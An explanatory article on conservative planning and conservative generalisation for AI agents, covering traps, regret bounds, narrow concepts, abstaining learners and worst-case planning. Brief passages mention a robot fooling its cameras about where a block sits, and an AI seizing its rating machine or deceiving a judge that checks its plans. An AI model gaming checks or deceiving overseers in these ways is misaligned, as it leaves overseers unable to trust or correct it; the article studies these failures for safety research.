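# Conservative planning and conservative generalisation in AI agents

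## Why an agent needs caution when some mistakes cannot be undone

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the result, and uses its observations to choose its next action. Conservative methods restrict an agent to actions it can be confident are safe despite what it does not know about its surroundings. The subject belongs to AI safety research, and most of its mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. It covers both how an agent should generalise from examples that people have approved and how it should plan while several accounts of its surroundings remain possible. Both matter most where a single mistake can do lasting damage, as in surgery or the control of a spacecraft.

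### Basic terms

A robot that cleans the floors of an office is an example of an agent. Its environment is everything it senses and acts on: the floors, the furniture, the people and one open stairwell. At each step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward half a metre, and receives an observation and a reward, a number that scores the step. The designers might give one point for each patch of dirt removed. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, based on what it has seen so far. "Roll forward until the bumper touches something, then turn left" is a policy.

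Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the usual mathematical model of such a problem, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. The agent observes the state, which contains everything that bears on what happens next. For the robot, a state could be its position, its battery level and a map of the remaining dirt. What happens when it rolls forward then doesn't depend on how it reached the corridor.

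The agent rarely knows these probabilities and rewards at the start. A world-model is a hypothesis about them. The posterior is the probabilities an agent assigns to its world-models after updating on its observations by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a dark patch being a rug and being the stairwell. Its depth sensor then returns a weak echo, which happens 80% of the time over a stairwell and 20% of the time over a rug. The posterior probability of the stairwell is now 80%.

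Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. If the best policy would have collected 600 points in a shift and the robot collected 540, its regret is 60. Jan Leike, in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the regret of a policy π in an environment μ after m steps as

R_m(π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ).

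How fast regret grows is what matters for learning. Sublinear regret means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually does about as well as the benchmark. For a gambler choosing among k slot machines, worst-case regret grows roughly as the square root of km, where m is the number of plays. With ten machines and a million plays, that is about 3,000 points, or 0.3% of a point per play. Linear regret means that the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step, however long it runs.

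### Two worlds and one irreversible choice

A trap is a state from which an agent can never recover the long-run reward it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example with two possible worlds to show that traps make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions. In the a-safe world, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, so it can keep collecting that reward forever. Action b takes it to a state where the reward is always 0, whatever it does afterwards. In the b-safe world, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which world it is in.

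The best policy collects m points in m steps in either world. For any learner, let p be the probability that its first action is a. The learner has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both worlds. In the b-safe world, it falls into the trap immediately with probability p, so its expected regret is at least pm. In the a-safe world, it does so with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret is at least (1 − p)m. These two bounds add up to m, so in at least one of the worlds the expected regret is at least m/2 and therefore linear in m.

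| What the learner does | Regret in the a-safe world | Regret in the b-safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a at every step | 0 | m |
| Takes b at every step | m | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin, then keeps to the result | m/2 | m/2 |
| Waits forever, if a waiting action pays 0 | m | m |

Skill after the first step cannot help, because the agent learns which world it is in only from the first reward, and by then it is either safe or in the trap. A prior belief does not remove the difficulty either. An agent that is 90% sure a is safe will take a, and it still loses m points if it is wrong. If the agent has a third action, waiting, that gives no reward, it can use it to avoid the trap, but it then gives up the whole reward and learns nothing about a or b.

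Leike credits a closely related example to Marcus Hutter's work from 2005. In that example, the first action sends the agent either to "heaven", which gives a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", which gives a reward of 0 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it the Heaven or Hell problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). In Kosoy's version, an agent that chose well is still one step from the trap. Many learning algorithms take a random action a fixed share of the time so that they keep testing every option. If that share is 10% and there are two actions, the agent has a 5% chance of taking the ruinous one at each step, even after it has learned that the other is better. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 100 steps is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

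### How most of the theory avoids the problem

Many theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee sublinear regret, but they rely on assumptions that rule out the example above.

The most direct assumption is that there are no traps. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 by following a suitable policy, so it can always return to an earlier state. Leike uses a weaker condition, recoverability, which compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best one from the start. The difference between the rewards they can expect after the switch must shrink to zero as time passes. Given this condition and well-behaved discounting of future rewards, Leike proves sublinear regret for any policy whose expected shortfall from the best continuation tends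 to zero. In the two-world example the difference stays at 1, so the theorem does not apply.

Another approach is to assume restarts. If someone returns the agent to its starting state every ten steps, the learner that wrongly tries b loses at most ten points and never tries b again. Its regret over 1,000 steps is then at most 10 instead of 1,000. This assumption reasonably describes how a chess program or a simulated robot is trained. Kosoy objects to it for tasks such as surgery, rescue or flying a spacecraft, where nobody can restart the real system and a simulation may omit important details.

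Another approach keeps the traps but measures the agent only against the best it could still do from its present position. An agent in hell then scores perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment their performance approaches the best still available to them. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an option that used to be poor may have become excellent. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, in the sense that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than some small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or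 "incapacitated".

The proof assumes that the true environment offers no course of action with near-maximal reward forever, although Cohen and colleagues note that the conclusion holds even without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The result concerns the infinite long run and does not establish when the disaster would happen. It does show that the standard itself causes the problem, since an agent that meets it more fully also explores more dangerously. Cohen and colleagues also warn that an algorithm that wrongly assumes a bell-shaped distribution of noise usually does slightly worse than expected, whereas one that wrongly assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail completely.

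*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that an agent cannot do all its dangerous learning in a laboratory, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that its training did not contain. If it learns only by trial and error, it cannot tell whether an untried action will lead to "paradise or disaster". It needs another source of knowledge. Kosoy, for example, obtains a sublinear regret bound by letting the agent hand some of its decisions to an advisor.

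### Ignorance and chance

A cautious agent also needs to know what kind of uncertainty it faces. The robot may not know whether a loose floor panel will bear its weight, but an inspection would settle the matter. This is epistemic uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) attributes to a lack of knowledge that more data or better modelling can in principle remedy. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process itself and that more data does not reduce it within the chosen model.

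In the two-world example, each world is fully predictable once the agent knows which one it is in, so all of the agent's uncertainty is epistemic. Yet an agent that waits for a million steps, making an observation at each, learns nothing about which world it is in. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) formalises this situation. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. At another place, the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal odds and has no influence on the training data. Uncertainty about that label stays at one bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation at the second place removes it.

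Young concludes that uncertainty can be called reducible only with respect to particular data. More of the same experience reduces some uncertainty, but the rest can be reduced only by experience of other situations. An agent near a trap may have to enter the trap to get that experience. A long record of safe operation is therefore weak evidence about an action that the record does not include.

Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance also depends on the agent's model. A robot whose world-models leave out wet floors will treat its skids as random, and more data will not help it predict them. *Position* (2025) describes two views of such cases. One counts the skids as aleatoric (due to chance) because no model in the robot's model class can predict them, while the other does not, because a better model class would explain them. The second view is more useful for safety, because an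 agent that mistakes its own ignorance for chance has no reason to seek help.

When a risk comes from real chance, enquiry cannot reduce it, but the risk may still be worth taking. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the agent should then leave the decision to a human supervisor, who may well decide to take the risk. Plaut also prefers to call the errors that matter "irreparable" rather than "irreversible", since people can make up for some errors that they cannot reverse, for example by replacing a broken mug.

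### Conservative generalisation and conservative planning

Plaut describes a robot that has learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase in the way. Its training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and the robot cannot find out which by analysing that data more cleverly. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now faces.

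Conservative generalisation deals with such cases by drawing a narrow boundary around the approved examples. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article from Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, calls for a boundary that is relatively simple and admits as few things as possible. The boundary has to be simple because the narrowest one is a bare list of past examples, which would never let the robot make another cup. If it were simple but not narrow, the rule might be "coffee ends up in the mug", which the robot could satisfy while breaking a vase. A conservative rule might be "coffee ends up in the mug and the rest of the worktop is clear and undamaged". The worktop with the vase then falls outside the approved cases, so the robot is not permitted to carry on as usual.

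Conservative planning concerns how an agent reaches its goal. In the article *conservative concept*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has watched human players run around in a computer game and must now move a box across a room. The AI can fly, but a conservative plan would either keep it on the ground, as in the examples, or flag the flight as unusual so the user can check it. Even an agent with a narrow goal needs conservative planning, because it can reach an ordinary result by a dangerous method.

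The formal work uses "conservative planning" more broadly, to mean choosing actions that do acceptably well in every environment the agent still considers plausible (its plausible set). Suppose that waiting in the two-world example gave 0.2 points per step in both worlds, and that the two worlds were equally likely. An agent that maximises expected reward over 1,000 steps would take a or b, with an expected total of 500 points and an even chance of getting none. A pessimistic agent, which values each course of action by its worst result over the plausible set, would wait and get 200 points for certain.

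### What a method has to specify

Any method of this kind needs a source of information about safety, and the two-world argument shows that the agent cannot get this information by trial and error. Designers can write the knowledge in by hand, for instance as a list of forbidden actions or a policy already known to be safe. They can also supply approved examples, or give the agent access to a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that can choose an action when the agent asks. Kosoy favours involving a person, arguing that much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to formalise. The guarantee is only as reliable as its source, so a mentor who walks into traps will lead the agent into them.

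A method also needs a way to test confidence. Bayesian methods use the posterior, and most of their guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment (or the true mentor policy) is among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a dark patch is a stairwell, but the cleaning robot's designers gave it only two world-models for the patch, a rug and a wet floor. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so the stairwell's probability stays at zero whatever the depth sensor detects. The robot will grow confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits the evidence better, and even if it checks the fatal move onto the patch against every hypothesis it holds, it will approve the move.

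A larger set of hypotheses makes realizability easier to believe. Cohen and colleagues allow every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, whereas Kosoy's theorem covers a finite list of environments that includes the true one. A larger set also takes more computation. Murphy describes calculating such beliefs exactly as "wildly intractable" even for a standard class of problems in which the agent already has the correct model but cannot see the full state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid computing a posterior and assume that an action a mentor approved in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, so their approach depends on how similarity is measured.

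Engineers often train several neural networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Young's results show that in one training regime, the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. In another, it is noise left over from the networks' random starting values, and the engineer sets its scale. Agreement among such networks is therefore poor evidence that an action is safe.

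Finally, the method needs a fallback for when no action passes the test. The agent can ask for help, stop, or follow a default that its designers assume to be safe. In the original two-world example, where waiting gives zero reward, neither a nor b passes a worst-case test, so the agent has to use the fallback. Asking requires someone who answers in time, and Plaut notes that the agent needs a cautious way to behave until help arrives. Stopping suits the cleaning robot, but for a surgical robot halfway through an incision or a car in the fast lane, it may itself be the irreparable mistake. In such cases, the designers have to choose a default that is safe in situations they did not foresee.

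## Learning a narrow concept from approved examples

Approved examples are often the easiest safety knowledge to provide, because a person only has to point to things that are fine. But many rules fit the same examples and classify new cases differently. One way to choose among these rules is to look for what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a conservative concept, which has a simple and narrow boundary.

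### Odd numbers and burritos

Arbital illustrates the choice with a category of whole numbers. A person confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

| Rule | What it accepts besides the four examples |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 and 9^999 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
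| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

A learner that looks only for simplicity picks "all odd numbers". It then treats 9^999 as a full member of the category, although that number has little in common with the examples except being odd. Yudkowsky wants something like the two rules in the middle of the table. He gives no formula for how much complexity the learner should accept to get a narrower rule, so the proposal does not yet specify an algorithm for reaching its goal.

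The burrito problem applies the idea to an action. Designers show an AI five burritos and five other objects and ask it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might concern only shape and ingredients, and a burrito containing botulinum toxin could satisfy it. Adding a poisoned burrito to the examples and marking it as bad might teach the AI to avoid only botulinum, so it could still use ricin or radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hopes that with a narrow rule, the designers wouldn't have to think of every poison. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule that stays close to them should exclude all poisons.

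The boundary has to enclose burritos and not pictures of burritos. Two burritos can produce the same camera image even if only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky proposes drawing the boundary in the AI's model of what caused its observations. A commenter on Arbital recalls a case that the roboticist Chelsea Finn described. Researchers trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to achieve what it would recognise as success. The robot put the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The commenter thinks the researchers fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

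A conservative planner that has seen people cook burritos should cook one rather than assemble it with nanotechnology. It can avoid unusual steps or flag them for a person to check. Flagging is useful when the unusual method has an advantage, for example if every ordinary plan has worse side effects.

Yudkowsky also sees conservatism as a backup for other safeguards. Suppose an AI has to paint cars pink with as little impact as possible, and a loophole in its measure of impact lets it turn everything within reach into pink cars. That plan would involve steps like taking stars apart for material, which the AI would not take automatically because they resemble nothing that people have approved. But a powerful optimiser searches for whatever scores highest within the concept's boundary, and Yudkowsky concedes that even a simple and narrow concept may include some dangerous cases for it to find.

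### Christiano's objections

In a comment on the proposal, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI could instead hold a probability distribution over what people might mean by "burrito" and make the object most likely to be one. Yudkowsky replied that this might not be conservative. If the good examples are fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might raise the probability by making something fresher than any real burrito. It might also find a strange object whose appearance makes human judges certain that it is a burrito. He accepted that an object chosen to suit many hypotheses could be conservative in practice, but he thought that building in narrowness directly might be easier.

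Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, the designers rely on the AI to extend the concept to new data as they intended, which he considered hopeless. In the second, they have a process that can determine, given enough time, whether something is a burrito, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes about the verdict. An AI that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it without being told to, because producing definite burritos earns high reward. If so, ordinary training would produce conservative concepts, and they would hardly need research of their own.

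Yudkowsky doubted that such a process could exist. The AI might seize control of the rating machine or use a poison that its builders did not know about. Christiano answered that much depends on whether the judge has to be far more powerful than the AI or only modestly so. If the judge checks 1% of the AI's work, it can use 50 times the AI's resources on each check and increase the total resources used by only half. It can also assess the steps of a plan before the AI takes them, and inspect the computation that produced them. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough. The AI might still think of a deception that does not occur to the judge, and Christiano called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

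The disagreement therefore depends on whether a trustworthy judge is available. If one is, an AI can learn caution in training, provided that the judge sees each plan in time to stop a fatal one. Otherwise the AI has only the approved examples, and safety has to come from the narrow boundary around them. Another comment on Arbital points out that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage against one that accepts any method that works.

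### The tightest fit

Learning theory makes the idea precise by fixing in advance a class of rules that count as simple. A narrow concept is then a rule in that class that accepts as little as possible beyond the approved examples.

Suppose a person accepts any burrito that weighs 250 to 400 grams and is between 60 and 75 °C. On a chart of weight against temperature, the acceptable burritos fill a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The learner knows that the true rule is a box of this kind but not where its sides are. It sees five approved burritos: 280 grams at 70 °C, 295 at 64, 310 at 62, 330 at 73 and 350 at 66. The smallest box that contains them runs from 280 to 350 grams and from 62 to 73 °C.

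This box must lie inside the true one, because the true box contains all five examples and so extends at least as far as they do in every direction. The learner will therefore never accept a burrito that the person would reject. Its only mistake is to reject good ones, such as a burrito of 260 grams at 65 °C.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show how to calculate the number of examples that makes such refusals rare. Let ε be the share of good burritos that the learner may refuse, and δ the probability that it refuses more than that. With d features, the box has 2d sides. Along the inside of each side of the true box, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/(2d) of the good burritos. If at least one example falls in every strip, the learned box reaches into all of them, and it leaves out at most a share ε of the good burritos. The probability that m independent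 examples all miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/(2d))^m, which is at most e^(−mε/(2d)). The probability that they miss at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times that. Setting the result equal to δ gives

m = (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

If ε and δ are both 5%, the learner needs about 351 examples for two features and about 2,400 for ten. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives a sharper bound, proportional to (1/ε)(v + ln(1/δ)), where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can divide into accepted and refused in every possible way. For boxes, v is 2d. No learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The sharper bound grows at most fivefold between two features and ten, while the simpler one grows nearly sevenfold.

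The same reasoning works for other classes. The plausible set is every rule in the class that fits the examples, and the learner accepts only what all of those rules accept. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call this region the closure. It contains nothing that the true rule rejects, because the true rule is in the plausible set. For boxes the closure is also a box, but in other classes it can be more complicated than any single rule. If each rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line, the closure is a polygon, which may have hundreds of sides.

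Ben-David and colleagues study the case where the learner still has to choose a rule from the class. Suppose every rule accepts 0 and exactly one other number. If all the examples are 0, the closure contains only 0, so any rule in the class also accepts a number for which the learner has no evidence. A learner that always adds 1 will be wrong half the time if half of the later cases are 1s that the person rejects. A learner that picks the extra number at random from 100 candidates accepts any particular bad number with a probability of at most 1%. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for some classes such a randomised learner succeeds where every deterministic one fails. Randomising gives little protection when an agent chooses its own cases, because the agent can look up which extra number its rule accepts and produce that number.

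A similar problem arises when the true rule is outside the class. Suppose heavy burritos have to be hotter than light ones to be safe. The learned box includes the corner at 350 grams and 62 °C, even though none of the examples was both that heavy and that cool, and a burrito there may be unsafe. People who cook in the usual way would seldom make one, but an AI that has to provide as much food as possible with as little heating as possible would choose that corner. An optimiser may select from a small faulty region every time, even if the region would do little harm when cases arrive at random.

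Nobody can list the plausible rules so neatly for photographs and other rich data. *Open-Category Classification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes training a classifier to minimise its ordinary error plus two penalties, one for complexity and one for the share of all possible inputs that it assigns to a known category. Calculating that share is easy for a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple tests, but not for a neural network that classifies colour images. The post suggests several approximations but reports no experiments with them.

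### Learners that can answer "don't know"

When the burrito learner refuses a burrito outside its box, it has not established that the burrito is bad. A larger box would also fit the approved examples, so the refusal means "don't know". Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if both its "yes" and its "no" answers are always correct. A learner that always answers "don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the learner to be useful: with probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of cases on which it answers "don't know" must be at most ε.

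One example is the definition of a dependant in US tax law, which could be too complicated to learn in one step. A teacher breaks it into parts, such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", and teaches one part at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples and relies on a value only when all the remaining formulas agree on it. The finished program gives correct answers for ordinary families, but it can still answer "don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter when everyone in the generations between has died.

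El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyse the general strategy of answering only where all rules in the plausible set agree. They prove that it never errs if the true rule is in the class, and that no other error-free learner answers more often. As in the two-world argument about traps, a rival learner that answers a case on which two plausible rules disagree is wrong in the world where the other rule is true. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) extends this limit to settings where an adversary may alter the cases.

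For a class of N rules and m labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner answers "don't know" on at most a share

(1/m)(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of cases. With 100 rules and 5% for both the share and δ, that requires about 1,450 examples. A learner that always answers and may be wrong 5% of the time needs only about 150 by the standard bound, which grows with the logarithm of N. Certainty is expensive because an example may eliminate only one rule. If each of 100 rules says that a different key opens a door, the learner may have to see most of the keys fail before it can be sure about the others.

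If there are infinitely many possible rules, there may be no guaranteed rate of answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which all the cases lie on two arcs that curve towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many points the learner has seen, another line can separate the next point from the rest of its arc, so the plausible rules disagree about every new case. The learner never errs, but it almost always answers "don't know". El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a guaranteed rate of answers for cases that follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. For straight-line rules, the learner can quickly test whether to abstain. It adds the new case to its examples first as a "yes" and then as a "no", and abstains if a straight line can separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples both times.

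These limits on abstention assume that new cases come from the same source as the examples. That assumption often fails for an agent, because its choices affect which cases it meets. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption. In its KWIK framework, an adversary picks the true rule and every new case. The learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "don't know", and it observes the outcome only when it says "don't know". One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "don't know" answers must stay below a fixed limit however long the run lasts.

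Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict whether there will be a fight each evening, without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. The learner answers "don't know" only when the remaining pairs imply different outcomes, so the evening's result eliminates at least one pair. It can therefore answer "don't know" at most 89 times, whereas memorising the result for every possible group could take 1,024 evenings. Learning is slower when outcomes are random. Their method needs about 738 tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure.

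KWIK's definition does not assume that cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, although *Open-Category Classification* objects that it does. The paper's more serious objection is that researchers had no efficient KWIK methods for rules as complex as those in neural networks.

Being certain only about "yes" can be much easier than being certain about both "yes" and "no". For rules that require several yes-or-no features to hold at once, a KWIK learner may have to say "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, where n is the number of features. That is about a million times for 40 features. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 for the same rules. Every mistake is a refusal of a good case, because the learner starts with the narrowest rule and widens it only when someone points out a wrong refusal. There is a similar gap for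 boxes. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), no learner can meet Rivest and Sloan's standard for boxes with two or more features. A cautious agent doesn't need that standard if refusing is safe, since a wrong refusal loses some reward but does not lead the agent into a trap.

### A feature that nobody measured

All of these guarantees treat two cases with the same measurements as the same case. If the learner measures only weight and temperature, it cannot distinguish a poisoned burrito of 320 grams at 68 °C from a wholesome one, and its box accepts both. More examples of wholesome burritos would only fix the sides of the box more precisely. Realizability fails here, as it did for the cleaning robot whose world-models all lacked a stairwell, because the person's real standard depends on poison and no rule in the class does. The learner therefore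 finds no disagreement among the rules and does not abstain.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) prove that, under certain conditions, a learner that can abstain can match the performance of the best rule in its class, even if the class contains no correct rule. But a rule based only on weight and temperature cannot reject a poisoned burrito without also rejecting every wholesome one of the same weight and temperature.

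The result changes if the learner also measures the toxin. The approved burritos contain none, so the tightest box has zero width in that dimension and excludes any burrito with a detectable trace, even if the learner has never seen a poisoned example. A learner that prefers the simplest rule would ignore the measurement, since the other features already account for the examples. Conservatism therefore helps in the burrito problem, but the designers still have to provide measurements that would reveal each poison.

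Measuring every feature would not work, because each extra feature raises the number of examples the learner needs, and some features never repeat. If the learner records the date, every burrito made tomorrow falls outside the box, and the learner refuses them all. The figure of 351 examples does not help here, because it holds only if tomorrow's burritos come from the same distribution as the examples. Somebody has to decide that toxins matter and dates do not, because the approved examples alone cannot determine this.

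### Extending concepts as the world changes

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues for extending concepts to new situations. He calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a goal no longer occur together or stop making sense. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal to such situations. Physicists did this with energy, which is not quite the same concept after relativity but clearly continues the old one. Armstrong's moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. A rule limited to the original intended meaning of that sentence would have left women out, and Armstrong counts the wider concept as a success.

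Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI built a test from pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad", so the intended goal could concern either the expression or the word. When the AI finds that the expression and the word don't always match, it should produce several candidate versions of its goal. There are an enormous number of candidates, since even a picture of two handwritten digits has hundreds of features, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Armstrong found that new unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice, because they show which features vary separately.

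To act on these candidates, the AI can use people's feedback on which to follow, or it can combine them cautiously, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose it divides 100 units of effort between real smiles and "happy" captions. An even split scores ln 50 + ln 50, or about 7.8. A split of 99 to 1 scores about 4.6, and leaving out either one scores minus infinity. The AI therefore produces a good amount of both. This is still a form of conservatism, but it applies to a set of extended concepts and lets the AI act in the new situation.

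Armstrong calls the cautious combination a placeholder and says that no theory shows whether extrapolation must succeed or fail. The combination works badly when the candidates directly oppose each other. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that the Bitcoin blockchain gets longer almost every day, so almost every day is strictly a new situation. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one once the chain reaches a certain length. The past data fit this candidate as well as the ordinary one, and after that point no balance would satisfy both. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at it. This policy is sensible and lets an AI keep working where a tightest-fit learner would refuse. But it gives up the guarantee against accepting bad cases, which depends on keeping every rule that fits the examples, however contrived.

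## Planning for the worst case over a set of possible environments

A learner that may answer "don't know" only has to notice when its plausible hypotheses disagree. An agent that has to act must still rank its actions, even though most of them turn out differently under different hypotheses. Worst-case planning ranks each action by the lowest expected reward it earns under any plausible hypothesis.

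### The max-min rule

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet on the right colour earns 1 point.

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Daniel Ellsberg described this urn in 1961. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both preferences, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the opposite. Ranking the bets by the worst-case column gives both preferences.

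The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this way of choosing its standard form in 1989. They proved that a person whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if holding a set C of probability distributions and choosing the action a with the highest value of

min over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

where u measures how good each outcome is and E_p is the average under the distribution p. One of their conditions concerns hedging: someone who is indifferent between two bets must like a coin toss between them at least as much. Black alone and yellow alone both have a worst case of 0, but a coin toss between them wins a third of the time whatever the urn holds.

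A larger C makes the rule more cautious. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary maximisation of expected reward. If C contains every distribution, only the worst possible outcome of each action counts.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The max-min rule picks the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per play. This choice earns at most 0.3 points per play less than the better machine would, which happens if the first machine pays at 0.7 and the second at 0.4. For an agent that always plays the first machine, the shortfall can reach 0.5. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also picks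 the second machine, so the two approaches differ only if the Bayesian's prior favours the first.

In this example the probabilities may change before every play, perhaps in response to what the agent does. The max-min agent therefore stays with the second machine even after the first has paid better a thousand times. This is sensible if an opponent is baiting the agent, but if the odds are fixed, the agent is ignoring useful information.

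### Robust Markov decision processes

Most plans take several steps, so the agent also has to consider where each action leads. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the theory for this case in 2005. A robust Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards like an ordinary one. But for each state s and action a, it has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, where the ordinary model has one. This is the uncertainty set. The worst-case value V(s) of a state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

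V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is a possible next state, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Without the minimum, this is the standard equation for planning in a known environment.

The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst distribution for any other. The planner can therefore work backwards, using the values of the next states to find the worst distribution for each state and action separately. Suppose there are 100 states, four actions and two candidate distributions for each of the 400 state-action pairs. The candidates can form 2^400 complete world-models, but one pass through the equation needs only 800 small calculations.

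This shortcut fails if the choices are linked. What happened in one state may then reveal what will happen in another, so the value of a state depends on how the agent got there. Finding the best policy for general uncertainty sets is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

The assumption makes the planner guard against combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel worth 10 points. The short route crosses a tiled hall and then a carpeted one. A technician has fitted either hard or soft wheels, and the robot doesn't know which. Hard wheels get it across tiles 70% of the time and across carpet every time, while soft wheels reverse these odds. If the robot gets stuck, it earns nothing. A detour over concrete always works, but the extra time reduces the score by 4 points.

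Solved backwards with γ = 1, the robust equation gives the edge of the carpet a value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because soft wheels are the worst case there. It gives the edge of the tiles a value of 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, because hard wheels are the worst case there.

| Route | Value with hard wheels | Value with soft wheels | Value from the robust equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

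The robot takes the detour, although the short route is better with either set of wheels, because it is protecting itself against wheels that are hard on the tiles and soft on the carpet. The error grows with the length of the plan. Over ten halls that alternate between tiles and carpet, the true chance of getting through is 0.7^5, or about 17%, with either kind of wheel, but the equation gives 0.7^10, or about 3%.

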